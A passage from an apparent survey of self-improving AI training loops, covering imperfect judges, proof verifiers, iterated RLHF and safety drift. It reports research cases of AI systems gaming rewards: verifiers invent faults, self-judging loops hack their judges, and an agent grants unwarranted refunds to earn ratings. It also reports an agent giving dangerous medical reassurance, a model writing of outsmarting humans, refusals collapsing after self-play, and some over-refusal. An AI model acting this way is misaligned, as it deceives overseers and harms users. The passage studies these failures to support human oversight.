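where θ* is a list of coefficients and ξ is random noise. The learner estimates θ* from a small amount of real data. In each later round it generates new values of y from its current estimate, the judge accepts or rejects each value, and the learner fits a new estimate to the accepted ones. The judge has its own belief about the coefficients, θ_c, and accepts a value if

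|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here r sets the judge's tolerance and σ_c allows for ordinary noise. The learner receives only the verdicts, never θ_c itself.

In an example with a single coefficient and x = 1, the true value is 0, the judge's belief is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, r is 1 and σ_c is 0.8. The judge then accepts values between −1.3 and 2.3. A learner whose estimate is −2 generates values centred on −2, and about 24% of them fall in that range. If the sample is large, the next estimate is the average of the accepted values, −0.71, so one round of yes-or-no verdicts moves the learner more than halfway to the judge's belief.

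The same judge also moves a learner that starts at the correct estimate, 0. After one round the estimate becomes 0.16, because the accepted range extends further above 0 than below it. A stricter judge, with r = 0.5, would move it to 0.28. Making the judge stricter moves the learner towards the judge's belief faster but doesn't change the final estimate.

The size of the pull varies with the learner's position, but suppose for simplicity that the learner's distance from the judge's belief shrinks by a fifth each round. If the learner starts at −2 and the judge's belief is 0.5, the learner's estimate after k rounds is 0.5 − 2.5 × 0.8ᵏ.

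| Round | Learner's estimate | Error | Distance from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 3 | −0.78 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| 5 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 7 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

The error falls almost to zero at round seven, then rises towards 0.5. The distance from the judge shrinks in every round, so anyone measuring progress by the judge's approval would see steady improvement and have no reason to stop at round seven.

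Whether the error rises again depends on where the learner starts. A learner that starts at 3 approaches from the other side, so its error falls towards 0.5 and never rises. One that starts at 0.2 gets worse from the first round. All of them end with the same error as the judge.

Yi and colleagues prove a general version of this for p coefficients:

E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + pσ² Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / nⱼ

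The sum runs over the earlier rounds j, nⱼ is the number of accepted values per direction in round j, σ² is the noise variance, and ρ is a number below 1, like the 0.8 in the example. The first term shrinks every round. The second is sampling noise, which disappears only if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. The proof covers one way of choosing the inputs, but Yi and colleagues expect other reasonable choices to behave similarly. Without a judge, a round would on average leave the estimate unchanged, so any lasting improvement or error comes from the judge.

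### Why a biased judge can help at first

A small real dataset gives a noisy first estimate, which may be far off in either direction. Filtering reduces this variance at the price of some bias. In the one-coefficient example, let the first estimate be the average of n real data points. Its expected squared error is 1/n. If a round moves it a fifth of the way to 0.5 and the generated sample is very large, the expected squared error becomes

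0.64/n + 0.01

The first term is the remaining variance and the second is the squared bias. The round helps only if the learner started with fewer than 36 real data points. With ten points, the expected squared error falls from 0.100 to 0.073 after two rounds, but rises to 0.104 by the fourth, which is worse than at the start. Yi and colleagues prove a one-round theorem that describes the same trade-off, with an extra term for noise in the generated sample.

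A perfect judge avoids the bias, but even with unlimited samples the learner takes several rounds to reach the truth, because each round covers only part of the distance.

### Tests on digits and news summaries

In a simulated regression over 60 rounds, Yi and colleagues found that the learner converged to a biased judge's belief. They then trained an image generator on 500 handwritten MNIST digits. The judge was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, they kept, for each digit, the 10% of images that the judge rated most realistic, and retrained the generator on them. Selecting within each digit prevented the easiest digits from dominating the training set.

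With the best judge, the generator reached an image-distance score of 21.17, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Without a judge, quality got much worse. With weaker judges, trained on fewer real images, quality levelled off early or declined, as the theory predicts.

The best judge, however, had learned from all 60,000 images. Anyone with those images could have trained a better generator on them directly. The experiment is more relevant to a team that has a good judge but can't use its training data.

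In the second test, SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million weights, summarised news articles. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned it on 12.5% of a training set of articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise the training articles. A program scored each generated summary by counting the words it shared with the human one, and kept the top-scoring 12.5% for retraining. Over 15 rounds the score rose and then levelled off, while without filtering it fluctuated around its starting value.

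The judge needed a human reference text for every article, so supervision was not sparse. The judge and the measure of success also used the same kind of comparison with human summaries, so the judge was as accurate as the measure. The test shows that good filtering can sustain a training loop, but it doesn't show whether a language model first improves and then gets worse under a biased judge.

### How accurate a judge must be in one round

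Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive a threshold for a single round of filtering. In their model, a generator labels items with one of two classes and gets a share p of them wrong. The judge keeps a correct item with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept items becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

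p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and perfectly inaccurate if p is above it. The threshold is the point at which wrong items start to outnumber correct ones among those the judge keeps. A judge that keeps 95% of correct items and 20% of wrong ones can cope with a generator that is wrong up to 83% of the time. Without a judge, or with one that chooses at random, the limit is 50%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on a small Transformer trained to compute eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. Its answers were correct to within 1% for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the model often failed to pick it out, and the candidate it ranked highest was correct only 19.2% of the time.

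They then trained new models on up to 10 million generated answers. The judge kept every correct answer and a random share of the wrong ones. A new model outperformed the generator once p* passed about 0.65, which corresponds to a judge that keeps 54% of the wrong answers. The paper describes 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, but the generator was 20.2% accurate, so its error rate was about 80%. The two-class formula may be too pessimistic here because wrong eigenvalues are spread over many values, whereas with two classes every wrong answer to an item is the same.

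A more capable model isn't always a better judge. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries and compared several ways of selecting which ones to train on. Selecting with Llama-3, which was better at the task, worked about as well as selecting at random. Selecting with the Llama-2 generator itself worked better, and the model trained on those summaries outperformed the generator. Measured values of p* predicted this ranking. A team can therefore compare candidate judges before training by labelling a sample of outputs and recording which ones each judge keeps, although the labelling requires trusted answers.

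### Errors that the judge always misses

For reinforcement learning on fixed questions, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the threshold mentioned earlier: wrong answers come to dominate only if the verifier accepts them more often than it accepts correct ones. Otherwise, random verifier errors only slow learning.

This seems to conflict with the theorem about convergence to the judge's belief, since even a fairly poor judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The conflict disappears if these acceptance rates can change during training. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 38% contain ordinary errors and 2% contain an error hidden from the judge. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 10% of those with ordinary errors and all of those with the hidden error. Each round, the new model reproduces exactly the mix that the judge accepted.

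| Round | Correct | Errors usually caught | Errors always missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 1 | 90% | 6% | 3% |
| 3 | 96% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| 20 | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| 33 | 48% | 0% | 52% |

At the start, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and only 14.5% of wrong ones. Once the ordinary errors are gone, nearly all the remaining wrong answers contain the hidden error, so the judge accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. The share of all answers it accepts rises from 60% at the start to 95% after round 33.

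The hidden error grows in this example only if the judge rejects some correct answers. If it accepted them all, the hidden error would stay at about 3% of accepted answers once the ordinary errors had gone. That resembles a result in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study of reinforcement learning with weak test suites for code. On average, the share of wrongly accepted programs fell slightly in one model family and stayed flat in the other two. But an average error rate wouldn't show that close to half of the reward for wrongly accepted programs went to code with real bugs, mostly on tasks that inspecting the tests could have identified in advance.

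*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes correcting rewards for the verifier's estimated error rates. An appeals procedure estimates how often the verifier rejects correct answers during training. This can help with random mistakes, but it can't identify the answers with the hidden error, because the verifier gives them the same verdict as correct ones.

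### Selection by preference

Many judges pick a favourite rather than decide what is correct. Users of image generators, for example, often choose one of four pictures, and the chosen pictures may end up in later training data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse what happens when each new model trains on such choices. If people choose from a very large number of outputs, the probability of an output x changes to

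pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) e^r(x) / E[e^r]

where r(x) measures how much people like x and the denominator is an average over the current model's outputs. Small preferences therefore compound. Suppose a model writes equally good summaries in three styles, a third in each, and the values of e^r are 10, 9 and 8. People would choose the first style over the second only 53% of the time. After ten rounds, the first style makes up 69% of the output, and after 30 rounds 96%. None of the summaries is wrong, but two styles have almost disappeared.

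Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises towards its maximum while its variance falls to zero. The reward rises fastest when outputs differ most in how much people like them, so improvement reduces the variety that further improvement depends on. Choosing from fewer alternatives slows both effects. They also show that t rounds of selection from a very large number of outputs are equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the original model. After thirty rounds, the penalty has a thirtieth of its one-round weight, even if nobody changes a setting.

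They tested the theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They used a classifier to simulate the preferences and kept 2,500 of 50,000 generated images in each round. When the reward favoured planes, the generator produced almost nothing else after ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the mix of classes also became uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A developer might well choose confidence as a neutral measure of quality without expecting it to skew the mix.

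Mixing in real images, at twice the weight of selected ones, kept the classes roughly balanced while the average reward still rose. A theorem in the paper limits how far the model can move from the real data if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the mix, where K is the number of alternatives in each choice. This threshold is cautious. If each choice in the experiment was among 20 images, the theorem covers only selected shares below 5%, yet the loop stayed stable with a share of one third.

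The theory assumes that preferences stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's preferences change as the model does, which can lead to preference drift as well as a loss of variety. Reference data also stabilise the loop in this case, and the paper gives a method for choosing the data and their share of the mix.

### A proof checker that outgrew its expert labels

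One way to keep a judge accurate is to train it on expert verdicts and retrain it as the outputs change. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* for mathematical proofs, which have no final answer for a program to check against a key. They collected 17,503 proof problems from competitions and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal error. The researchers then trained a verifier model to list the faults in a proof and predict its score, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between the predicted score and the expert's.

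This reward had a loophole. If the expert gave a proof 0, the verifier could invent a fault, predict 0 and get full marks. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's criticisms, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned from those scores to check whether the faults were real. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score removed the reward for invented faults. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in predicting scores. But the meta-verifier measured this gain, so some of it may reflect criticisms that satisfied the meta-verifier without being better.

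The proof writer also had to assess its own work. Its reward weighted the proof at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. A fatally flawed proof could still receive 0.24 if the writer accurately admitted the flaws, but received nothing if the writer claimed it was completely correct.

As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find and expert labelling took longer. Shao and colleagues automated it in three steps:

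1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a real fault, it gets 1. The program discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with expert judgement, though the paper gives no figure. Experts also graded the final model's competition proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is better evidence than the verifier's scores, because the graders were not part of the training loop.

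Repeating the analysis helps if the verifier sometimes catches a fault and sometimes misses it. If it has a 30% chance of detecting a particular gap, eight independent analyses will catch it 94% of the time. But if it never detects a certain kind of gap, even 64 analyses won't help. The automatic procedure will label the proof as correct, and the next verifier will be trained on that label. Each round's proof writer also starts from the verifier's weights, so the two may miss the same kinds of gap. Experts can stop routine labelling, but they still need to check some of the proofs that the procedure has passed.

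### A critic that learns from checkable tasks

For research reports and other tasks without a correct answer, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model acts as its own critic and scores its replies against written criteria. Moonshot also trains the model on mathematics and coding tasks whose answers a program can check, and uses those results to update the critic throughout training so that its scores stay accurate as the model changes.

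This requires no new human judgements once the tasks and their answers exist, but it is unclear how much the training carries over to other kinds of judgement. Practice in detecting false calculations may help a critic spot a false statistic in a report, but it teaches the critic little about judging whether the report is tactful or covers what the reader needed. Kimi's announcement doesn't compare the updated critic with a fixed one, so the size of the benefit is unknown. People still have to supply the critic's starting preferences and criteria, and a bias in those could remain however many mathematics problems the critic trains on.

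If the judge keeps changing during training, a higher score may mean that the model has improved or that the judge has become more lenient. *Reward Engine* (2026) repairs the judge before training and freezes it while it is in use. It tests the judge against counterexamples and accepts a repair only if the judge still handles the accumulated earlier cases. Developers of a longer loop could test and repair the judge between rounds, which would keep scores comparable within each round and still let the judge improve as the model does.

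### Fresh preferences between rounds

In RLHF, the judge is usually a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. If a model trains against this judge for too long, it can start to exploit the judge's errors, which is called overoptimisation. The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons of the latest model's replies, retrain the reward model and start another round.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested training under an imperfect judge over four rounds, collecting comparisons for 1,000 instructions in each. A reward model with seven billion weights labelled the comparisons in place of people, so the researchers could measure true reward exactly. The model in training had 410 million weights, and most of the reward models trained on these labels had 70 million.

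After one round, the true reward turned sharply negative once the model had moved far enough from its starting point. After four rounds with refreshed reward models, the true reward stayed positive even at large distances from that point. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained with every method.

One of the two choices that mattered most was to keep all earlier comparisons and add the new ones, which worked better than using only the latest set. The improvement seems to come from the amount of data, since a mix of old and new comparisons no larger than a single round's set did only slightly better than the latest set alone. Averaging several smaller reward models did not match keeping all the comparisons, though combining larger ones came close.

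The second choice was to restart each round from the original fine-tuned model. When training instead continued from the previous round's model, overoptimisation in the second round did lasting damage, and the average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The model had already lost most of its variety, so a better judge couldn't repair it. Restarting gives up some possible progress, but it means the improved judge is training a model that can still change. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting partway between the old and new models. This improved steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

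The simulated labeller also defined success in these experiments, so it could not be wrong. Real annotators might consistently prefer longer replies, and new comparisons from the same people would then make the reward model copy that preference more accurately. Yi and colleagues' reasoning implies that refreshing a judge closes the gap between it and its labellers but does not correct the labellers' own errors.

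### The step that still needs people

| Judge | What people supply | What can run without them |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Scores for proofs and for criticisms; later spot checks | Labelling of new proofs |
| K2's critic | Starting preferences, written criteria, checkable tasks | Updates from results on checkable tasks |
| Refreshed reward model | New comparisons each round, simulated in the experiment | Scoring of replies between refreshes |

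The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes systems that train the scoring criteria along with the model. It notes that the reward can still depend on people. In the medical model Baichuan M2, for example, medical records, conversations and rubric standards determine what the evaluator learns to score highly.

Someone outside the loop still has to check the judge's verdicts on the latest model's outputs, especially those the judge accepts. Rejected outputs can show that a judge is too strict, but a hidden error appears only among the accepted ones. In the hidden-error example, a person who read 100 accepted answers from the model after round ten would expect to find about ten wrong ones. This check works only if the reader can recognise the error. If the judge learned from people who also miss it, the check needs different people or a test that doesn't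 depend on anyone's opinion.

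## Keeping values and safety behaviour from drifting

A training loop that rewards only correct arithmetic does nothing to preserve the model's other behaviour, even if its judge never makes a mistake. The model earns the same reward for answering 408 to 17 × 24 whether or not it still refuses to write malware, admits when it is unsure or puts its user's interests first. It learned those habits in earlier training, and they depend on the same weights that the loop keeps changing. Its score on a mathematics check set can therefore rise while it becomes easier to misuse.

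### Measuring a change in behaviour

Drift here means an unintended change in how a model treats people and their requests. Developers measure it by giving the model the same prompts before and after training, under the same settings, and comparing the replies.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) defines safety by the distance between a model's outputs and an ideal distribution that follows human standards. Part of that distance depends on how often the outputs are acceptable, and the rest depends on the mix of outputs within the acceptable and unacceptable groups. A model that refused every request would produce nothing dangerous but would still be far from what people want. Developers therefore need to test models on both harmful requests that they should refuse and harmless ones that they should answer.

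The usual safety scores measure different things. A refusal rate is the share of replies that explicitly refuse. A safe rate is the share that a judge doesn't classify as harmful, so a garbled answer can count as safe. An attack success rate is the share of replies to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that are harmful. All three scores concern harmful requests, as does most of the evidence on drift, and much less is known about drift in honesty.

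### Safety scores after self-play

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested the models that Zhao and colleagues had trained by self-play on short Python programs. The starting models were general and coding versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 14 billion weights. The first three columns below give safe rates. The last gives the refusal rate for requests to write malicious code, a test run only on the coding models.

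| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| General, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coding, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell. Some of the smaller changes could be chance, since the first one represents 18 of HarmBench's 400 prompts. But SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 prompts, so drops of six to nine points are unlikely to be chance. The smaller coding model refused 50 of 160 requests for malicious code before self-play and only one afterwards. An exact verifier kept the loop's answers correct but had no bearing on these refusals.

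Shao and colleagues also ran the loop themselves for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps. The safe rate drifted downwards throughout, so developers couldn't have fixed the problem by removing one bad update.

The safe rates are harder to interpret because the starting models were base models, not finished assistants. Some of their replies may have been rated safe only because they were useless. If so, a model's safe rate would fall as it got better at following instructions, even if its values didn't change. This explanation fits the coding refusals less well, because a useless answer isn't a refusal.

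The same researchers tested SEAgent, a program that operates a computer and trains on tasks chosen in response to its own failures. It completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of tests before this training and 55.3% afterwards. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tests involving CAPTCHAs. In one example, a user asked it to put a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, which it refused to do before training but did afterwards.

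Zhao and colleagues had noticed a different warning sign when they trained Llama-3.1-8B by self-play. The model's reasoning on one problem included an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this the "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such training loops still need oversight. The example doesn't show that self-play gave the model an ambition. They describe several such cases but give no rate to compare with the original model's, and a strange sentence is weak evidence of a goal because a model can reproduce phrases from its training text without acting on them. The case is still a good reason to read samples of a model's reasoning.

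### Later experiments disagree

Liu, Fu and Ho (*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, 2026) avoided the problem with base models by starting with models that already refused nearly all harmful requests. They ran 500 steps of self-training with Absolute Zero and with EVOL-RL, a GRPO-based method for mathematics. With EVOL-RL, the refusal rate on 520 harmful requests fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma-2-2B-IT and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Absolute Zero had a similar effect. Most of the decline came in the first 200 steps.

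In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, training left safety almost unchanged. The researchers trained five Qwen and Llama models on majority votes for 250 steps, using only competition mathematics problems, and measured the attack success rate on three sets of jailbreak prompts. The rate changed by six percentage points or less in 14 of the 15 comparisons and fell from 35% to 5% in the other. It never rose by more than two points.

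Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, go further. They report that reinforcement learning with checkable answers maintained or improved safety on five sets of harmful prompts. They also derive a limit on how much safety can change:

|change in safety| ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w], with w = e^(g/β)

For each way of answering a prompt, s is the probability that the answer is safe and g is the probability that it earns the reward. β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The covariance and average are over that model's answers. If safe and unsafe ways of answering earn the reward equally often, training to the optimum leaves safety unchanged.

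Suppose a model writes code carefully half the time and hastily the other half. Of the careful code, 95% is secure and 60% passes the tests. Of the hasty code, only 65% is secure, but 80% passes. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of hasty code by e², or about 7.4. The hasty share rises to 88%, and the share of secure code falls from 80% to 69%. If both styles passed equally often, neither share would change.

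The theorem treats each prompt separately. A mathematics reward is zero for every possible reply to a request for malware, so the theorem predicts no change in those replies. But the model uses the same weights for mathematics problems and malware requests, so training on one can still change its replies to the other, as in Ding's account of collapse. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the losses that Liu and colleagues measured.

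Differences in the training data may explain part of the disagreement. Khattar and colleagues used about 80 fixed problems, and He and colleagues found that training on very small sets changed a model's general behaviour little. Cho and colleagues used school word problems with human-made answers in their own runs and stopped training early. Self-play, by contrast, keeps producing new problems and trains the model to write them as well as solve them. Researchers could test this by training the same model with and without self-play for the same number of updates and comparing its refusals.

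### Harmless data can still weaken refusals

Shao and colleagues found that safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Filtering out harmful text therefore can't guarantee that a model stays safe.

An experiment by Khattar and colleagues suggests one reason. They added 50 harmless instruction-following prompts to the mathematics problems and again trained on majority votes. The attack success rate rose in all three models for which they show results. They suggest that rewarding a model for following instructions makes it more likely to follow any instruction, including a harmful one. If so, developers should treat a general rise in compliance as a possible side effect of useful training.

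In most loops, the model that writes the training data is an earlier version of the one that learns from it. If the earlier version has drifted, the new one starts with that drift in its weights, and filtering the training data can't remove it. Training on the earlier version's output could also reinforce habits that are hard to see in any single example. But the experiments here don't show that harmless data carry hidden traits from one model to another, because a general increase in compliance could produce the same results.

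Training data from a model with the same origin can also be useful. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a frozen copy of the original model writes the safety training data. Before each harmful prompt, the program adds an instruction stating that the request is harmful. The copy then reasons about the danger and refuses, and the model trains on these responses. Because the copy never changes, it has to write the data only once.

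### Does a closed loop have to become unsafe?

Wang and colleagues argue that no group of AI agents can keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay safe at the same time. In their model, each round depends only on the state left by the previous one, so information about human standards can never increase from one round to the next.

Information that can't increase may still stay the same, so this step doesn't prove that safety must decline. Their second step explains how it could decline. As in model collapse, behaviour missing from a round's sample can disappear. A mathematics loop fits this description closely, since its data may include no harmful requests and therefore no refusals.

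Complete isolation is also easy to avoid. Developers who save the original model keep everything it learned about human standards, however far later versions drift. They can compare each new version with the original, use it to generate training examples as in ThinkSafe, or restart training from it.

### Drift in goals when the weights stay fixed

Some agents improve by storing experience and consulting it later, without changing their weights, but they can still drift. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had changed themselves in such ways failed safety checks in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, compared with 833 for unchanged agents. The change made some cases safer, since 242 failed only with the original agents, but 514 failed only with the changed ones. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that stored experience made every tested model more vulnerable to attack,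 even when the experience came entirely from harmless tasks.

Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60. In a separate test, a medical agent whose stored cases favoured reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

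Testing whether agents refuse forbidden requests would miss both failures, because neither user made one. The agents had learned to pursue approval instead of the purpose that approval was supposed to measure. One sentence of human guidance, telling agents to treat stored experience as reference material and decide for themselves, substantially reduced the average unsafe rate in such tests, from 71.8% to 51.4%. The agents still behaved unsafely in about half the tests.

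### Supervision by written principles

People can state what they want once and have a model apply it many times. Bai and others introduced an influential version of this, Constitutional AI, in 2022. As *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes it, the model criticises its own output against written rules, and AI feedback replaces some of the human labels for harmlessness. The human input is mainly the rules, plus the earlier training that taught the model to understand them.

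A set of rules can be shorter and easier to revise than a labelled dataset, but the model still has to interpret the rules. The rule "Refuse to help with violence" might lead a model to reject a question about how to kill a process on a computer. XSTest measures this problem with harmless questions that look dangerous.

*PolicyAlign* (2026) trains a model directly from a written safety policy by having it learn from its own responses to that policy. This improved safety on every benchmark and with all three models tested. However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered only 88.8% of the harmless XSTest questions after the training, down from 94.4%, so the share it failed to answer doubled. It answered even fewer after ordinary supervised fine-tuning for safety (81.6%) and after a competing method called AlphaAlign (84.0%).

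Writing the rules once may not be enough in a long training loop, because how the model applies them can change even if the text doesn't. Developers can detect this by keeping a set of borderline cases with agreed verdicts and checking whether each new version of the model still reaches those verdicts.

### When the learner judges itself

In self-rewarding training, the model grades its own replies and the next version trains on those grades. The judge can therefore share the learner's errors and change along with it. Chen and colleagues say that self-rewarding loops "hack their own judges", and they consider the safety stakes highest when a system rewrites its own definition of improvement.

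Suppose 60% of a model's replies flatter the user and 40% are honest. In each round, the model writes two replies to every question, a judge picks one, and the next version of the model writes flattering and honest replies in the same proportions as the chosen ones. Suppose also that when the model is the judge and one reply is flattering and the other honest, it picks the flattering one as often as it currently writes flattering replies, which is 60% of the time in the first round. The table compares this self-judging with two judges whose preferences stay fixed.

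| Judge | Flattering replies at the start | After round 1 | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current model | 60% | 65% | 80% | 97% |
| A frozen copy of the first model | 60% | 65% | 74% | 81% |
| An outside judge that prefers honesty 60% of the time | 60% | 55% | 45% | 35% |

Freezing the judge slows the drift but doesn't reverse it, because the frozen copy keeps the model's original preference. The outside judge reverses the drift even though it chooses wrongly in 40% of mixed pairs. Frequent mistakes do less damage here than mistakes biased in the same direction as the learner's. As with majority votes, the outcome of self-judging depends on the model's initial preference. A model that began with 40% flattering replies would have almost eliminated them.

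Khattar and colleagues saw a similar effect when they mixed jailbreak prompts into training on majority votes. They conclude that voting strengthens whichever behaviour already dominates. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave harmful replies to 82% of one set of prompts before training and 94% afterwards, while models that mostly refused became more likely to refuse.

But on the same prompts, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 74% to zero, which doesn't fit that rule. Their description of the vote suggests why. The program used the last token of each reply as its label, and refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful replies end in many different ways. Refusals could therefore win the vote even when they were a minority. The loop rewarded the most uniform behaviour, which happened to be safe here but needn't be elsewhere.

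Judged by the attack success rate alone, the models appeared to become safer, but every model ended up with lower mathematics scores than after training without the jailbreak prompts. In the worst case, Llama-3-8B scored zero, compared with 14% when it trained on the mathematics problems alone. The models had begun to use stock phrases, including one that declared the answer to be 0.

### Holding safety behaviour in place

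Developers can try to restore safety after a self-improvement loop ends or protect it during training. Shao and colleagues added a short round of safety training after self-play, which raised the smaller general model's safe rate on HarmBench from 59.5% to 62.75%, close to its original 64%. They describe the recovery as partial, but the remaining gap is only five prompts out of 400. A larger test could show whether the recovery was complete.

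Liu and colleagues compared two forms of protection during training. The first added a safety reward model, which penalised unsafe outputs. With it, refusals fell less, but capability also improved less.

The second method works on the model's internal features. The researchers used 1,429 harmful prompts from three datasets to find features that contribute to refusals. These made up less than 2% of the features they examined. Switching them off in the Llama model reduced its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. During self-training, the program added a penalty whenever the chosen features moved away from their original values. Refusal rates stayed above 95%, and capability rose about as much as it did without the penalty.

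The method looks promising, but Liu and colleagues give the penalty weight as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, a discrepancy that matters to anyone who wants to replicate their work. Their comparison suggests that a weight of 0.5 produces a refusal rate of only about 90%, so a weight of 0.1 is unlikely to explain the main results. With a weight of 0.8, they report that the model wrongly refused fewer than 18% of 1,000 harmless requests, which could still be well over 100.

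Anchoring also preserves only the behaviour that developers thought to look for. Features that produce refusals may have little to do with honesty or with whether an agent pursues ratings at a customer's expense. Anchoring preserves the original model's mistakes too, including any failure to refuse harmful requests.

### Human input for each risk

The harmful and harmless prompts used to test a model should stay out of its training. Liu and colleagues kept them separate by using one set of prompts to find the refusal features and another to measure refusals. People also need to update the test prompts as the model gains abilities, because a test written for a chatbot won't cover an agent that can issue refunds.

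| Risk | Human input |
|---|---|
| The model stops refusing harmful requests | A behavioural check set of such requests, run on the original and every saved version |
| The model starts refusing harmless requests | Harmless prompts that look dangerous, and written principles that say what to allow |
| The model's reading of its principles changes | Borderline cases with agreed verdicts, and people to revise unclear rules |
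| The model rewards its own bias | Preferences or verdicts from people outside the loop |
| An agent pursues ratings over its real purpose | Expert review of complete conversations and actions |

The last of these is the hardest to automate. A doctor would see that advising a gunshot victim to breathe deeply is dangerous, but a judge trained on user ratings might rate the advice highly for its calm tone. Shao and colleagues recommend running automatic safety tests before each update takes effect and saving a safe version to restore, but they would require human review of any attempt to change an agent's basic goals or safety limits.

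## When to call on people, how to detect drift and when to stop

A saved safe version of the model is useful only if someone notices in time that the current version has gone wrong. The most reliable ways to detect this require human answers, which the team may also want for training. A team with little expert time must therefore decide when to use it and what to use it for.

### Three schedules for the same amount of work

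Suppose experts can answer 1,200 questions over a 12-round loop. They could answer them all before the first round, answer 100 in every round, or wait until a warning sign appears.

Answers people give at the start can help in every later round, but they can't address a weakness that develops after that. SeRL's Llama model stopped improving after three rounds, and Pu and colleagues' most stable run also levelled off.

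Regular human input can keep up with the loop as it changes, as the refreshed comparisons of Wolf and colleagues did. However, the team has to provide it even when nothing is wrong, and damage can still happen between checks. In Lin's code-training experiments, the sharp decline typically began around step 17 of a 20-step campaign, so a check at the end could find the damage but not prevent it. For the three-billion-parameter model, a controller that acted only between campaigns still raised the final score from 4.9% to 9.5%, slightly more than the 8.2% from stopping within campaigns. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the same controller made no clear difference, while stopping within campaigns nearly doubled the score. The team therefore has to find the right interval between checks for each setup.

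Calling on experts only after a warning takes the least expert time if the loop never needs help. But the warning has to come early enough, and experts have to be available at short notice. In the CARE experiments, a label had no effect through GRPO once every attempt at a problem gave the same wrong answer, so help that arrives after a collapse may be useless.

### Does the timing of outside data matter?

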